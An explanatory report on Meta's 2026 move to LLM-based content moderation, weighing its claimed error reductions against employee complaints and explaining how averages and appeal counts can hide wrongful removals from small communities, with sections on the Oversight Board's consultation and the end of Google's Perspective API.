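- In June 2026, the Financial Times reported that LLMs had already replaced half of all human review requests. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, Meta planned to raise this to nine in ten for certain types of content by the end of the year.

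The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the first half of the change to 2025, which would put much of the change before the March announcement. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) overstates the planned 90%. Its headline applies the figure to staff instead of tasks, and the article omits that the figure covers only certain types of content.

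None of these reports says how much hate speech the LLMs review. Meta's March statement doesn't mention hate speech. Its test results cover scams, hacked accounts, fake celebrity accounts and sexual solicitation. For sexual solicitation, the new systems caught twice as many violations as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. That result may not carry over to hate speech, because people disagree more about which posts count. Meta claims the systems can adapt to changing "code words, emoji meanings, and slang", but it gives no result for this.

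Meta's job cuts in May were mostly separate from its move to AI moderation. The Reuters investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) describes Project OT, a plan to have AI do much of the daily work of Meta's own employees. Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its staff, and cancelled a second round. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* reports disappointing results from AI agents that write code, which are weak evidence about moderation. The first people to lose work to AI moderation are employed by outside companies whose contracts Meta doesn't renew.

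### The employees' account and Meta's

In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been "a mess". According to Harrison Dupré's (2026) summary of their complaints in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, the AI systems have trouble with nuance, particularly outside English, and often take down posts that the rules allow. Some of the remaining teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff. Users whose posts are wrongly removed find it harder to get them back, even if they know someone at the company.

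Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more actual violations. It added that users can appeal, and denied that it enforces its rules according to anyone's politics.

The employees are anonymous and give no error rates. They also have reasons to dislike a system that has replaced their colleagues, and they probably hear about its failures more often than its successes. But they see cases that outsiders don't, and insiders had made a similar complaint to the Financial Times in June. Meta, in turn, has an interest in concluding that the system works well. The Financial Times's informants said the change would save billions of dollars and help pay for the company's AI investments, though Meta denies that this is its main reason.

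Both accounts could be true. A system can make fewer mistakes overall and still do badly on nuanced posts in languages other than English.

### What it would take to check the figures

An outsider would need to know at least the following:

- **Which posts were in the test.** People and models have to judge the same ones. If LLMs first clear the easy posts from the queue, the human reviewers are left with the hard ones and will have a higher error rate even if they are just as good.
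- **Who decided what counted as a mistake.** The answers could come from policy experts, ordinary reviewers or another LLM. Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise online. If similar decisions supplied the correct answers, the models would get credit for copying those reviewers, including where they were wrong.
- **Which model Meta tested.** It had been using Google's Gemini, but by June it had told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The "latest" figures in November were the same 13% and 10% that the press had reported in June, so they may describe a system that Meta has since replaced. Systems from different companies can give very different verdicts on the same sentence.
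- **The error rates for each language and each group of users**, with false positives and missed violations counted separately.

The effect on users also depends on whether the 13% is a drop in the number of wrongful removals or in the share of removals that are wrong. Suppose human reviewers correctly remove 1,000 posts and wrongly remove 111, so that 10% of their removals are mistakes. If the LLMs make 13% fewer mistakes, they wrongly remove about 97 posts. But if the share of removals that are mistakes falls by 13%, from 10% to 8.7%, they wrongly remove about 105, because they also correctly remove 1,100 posts instead of 1,000. In that case, the number of wrongful removals falls by only 6%.

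The total number of mistakes could rise even if the error rate falls, because LLMs are cheap and Meta says they can increase capacity in any language as needed. If the error rate per post falls by 13% but Meta reviews over 15% more posts of the same kind, it will make more mistakes overall.

Outsiders have had to rely on leaks for some of this information. York and McSherry (2026), writing for the digital rights group EFF in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, recall that documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen revealed an error rate for Meta's terrorism detection.

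### How one group can do worse

In this invented example, the average improves by 13%. Reviewers look at a million harmless posts, 50,000 of them by members of a small community that often uses reclaimed slurs.

| Authors | Harmless posts | Wrongly removed by people | Wrongly removed by LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small community | 50,000 | 2,500 (5%) | 5,000 (10%) |
| Everyone else | 950,000 | 47,500 (5%) | 38,500 (4.1%) |
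| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,000 (5%) | 43,500 (4.4%) |

The community's false positive rate has doubled, but it has too few posts to affect the total much, so Meta could still truthfully report 13% fewer mistakes overall.

There is no evidence that this has happened at Meta, but it's a realistic worry because some moderation models flag nearly every post that contains certain reclaimed slurs.

Meta says its new AI systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. This could greatly benefit people whose languages had little or no moderation. But the figure doesn't measure accuracy, and a language with few posts could have a very high error rate while barely affecting the overall average.

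### What appeals reveal

Appeals are the most obvious source of evidence about false positives. Users can explain a joke or a reclaimed slur that the reviewer misunderstood, and Meta acknowledges a mistake each time an appeal succeeds. A sudden jump in successful appeals in one language just after a change of model would be a good reason to investigate.

Appeals are much less useful for estimating an error rate. Suppose Meta removes 10,000 posts, users appeal 500 of the removals, and 200 of those appeals succeed. The 40% success rate can't be applied to all 10,000 removals, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case. Even if every appeal decision is correct, the appeals would show only that at least 200 removals were wrong and at least 300 were right, so the share of wrongful removals could be anywhere from 2% to 97%.

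Comparing appeals between groups can mislead too. Suppose the models wrongly remove 1,000 posts from each of two communities, and users appeal 20% of the removals in the first and 5% in the second. The first community will file 200 appeals and the second 50, so the second will appear to have a quarter as many wrongful removals. Its members may appeal less often because they don't know how to, or because they expect to lose.

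Some mistakes can't lead to an appeal. Insiders told the Financial Times that the models had made harmless posts invisible as well as blocking them, and users can't appeal if they don't know that their post is hidden. Someone who writes a hateful post won't complain that Meta left it up, so Meta depends on other users to report it, and they may not recognise a coded attack.

The number of appeals can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. If Meta's employees are right that it has become harder to reach anyone who can help, some users will give up on appealing, and the drop in appeals will make moderation look more accurate. Meta's new AI support assistant could increase appeals, since it explains why a post was removed and how to appeal.

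Meta says people will keep a key role in appeals over disabled accounts, but it makes no such promise for appeals over individual posts. An LLM that reviews a mistaken removal made by itself or a similar model may well repeat the error. Meta has also trained its models on appeal decisions, so communities that rarely appeal will have given the models fewer corrections to learn from.

A better test would be to randomly sample the posts that the models removed and those they left up, whether or not anyone complained, and have people who know the language and the community judge them. This would be expensive, especially for rare kinds of hate, but Meta already has the posts.

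### The Oversight Board's consultation

The Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, responded to Meta's plans within days of the March announcement in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They welcomed the possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users and less exposure of human reviewers to horrible material. They also warned that AI systems "still struggle with the nuances of sarcasm, humor and coded language", and urged Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones. The two percentages Meta gave the press provide much less information than the co-chairs requested.

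On 1 October, the Oversight Board announced research on how the whole industry should use LLMs for moderation (*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026). The Board aims to produce guidance that respects free expression, reduces harm and meets human rights standards. It was already considering coded hate, and its *Public Comments Portal* lists an October 2025 case about emojis used to dehumanise Black people.

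CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, sent the Board a comment mainly about hate that moderators miss. It describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the text "- 6 million" and a juice box emoji, which stands for "Jews" because "juice" sounds similar. A capable model could probably classify this video as hateful without decoding the emoji, but only if it processes the picture and the text together. The same emoji in a comment would be much harder to interpret. CyberWell also wants companies to check usernames, comments and audio, and to enforce the rules consistently against accounts with many followers.

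The European Center for Nonprofit Law (ECNL) focuses more on what moderation can do to civil society and public debate. Its position comes from earlier research, not from a submission to the Board. ECNL's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* acknowledges that human review is costly, hard to scale and often psychologically harmful, but ECNL argues elsewhere that LLMs should support human decisions instead of replacing them.

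CyberWell also wants human oversight, but the two groups would probably disagree about where to set the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more coded antisemitism but also remove more harmless posts. The Board can recommend that companies measure both kinds of error, but it would still have to say how many wrongful removals are acceptable for each hateful post caught.

### The end of Perspective API

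Smaller platforms are moving to LLMs for a different reason, the shutdown of Google's Perspective API after 31 December 2026. The API began as a free tool to help websites keep their forums and comment sections civil, according to Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), and AI companies later used it to test their models' output. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, attributes the shutdown to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It offers no direct help with moving to another service.

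On a support forum for Discourse, software that many online communities run on, users have already discussed alternatives to Perspective. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, one asks whether to switch to general LLMs, as with spam filtering. Another reports that customers already use an LLM feature that can do everything Perspective did and adapt to each community's rules. A third had found Gemini Flash 2.0 inadequate for their community and was advised to try a newer version.

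The switch may well improve moderation, given Perspective's poor record on African American English and reclaimed slurs. A forum for gay users can tell an LLM that reclaimed slurs are welcome. But a volunteer running a forum is unlikely to have a few hundred labelled posts to test whether the instruction works. The forum will also depend on the model it chooses. Speakers on a panel summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks* (2025) warned that a handful of companies build the models that smaller companies deploy, so one company's mistakes could recur on thousands of sites.

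Researchers will also lose access to Perspective, whose scores many studies of toxic language have used. These include the 2023 test of hateful sentences with dog whistles, which nobody outside Google will be able to rerun on the original system from January 2027. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) treat the closure as a lesson about relying on a company's product for measurement.
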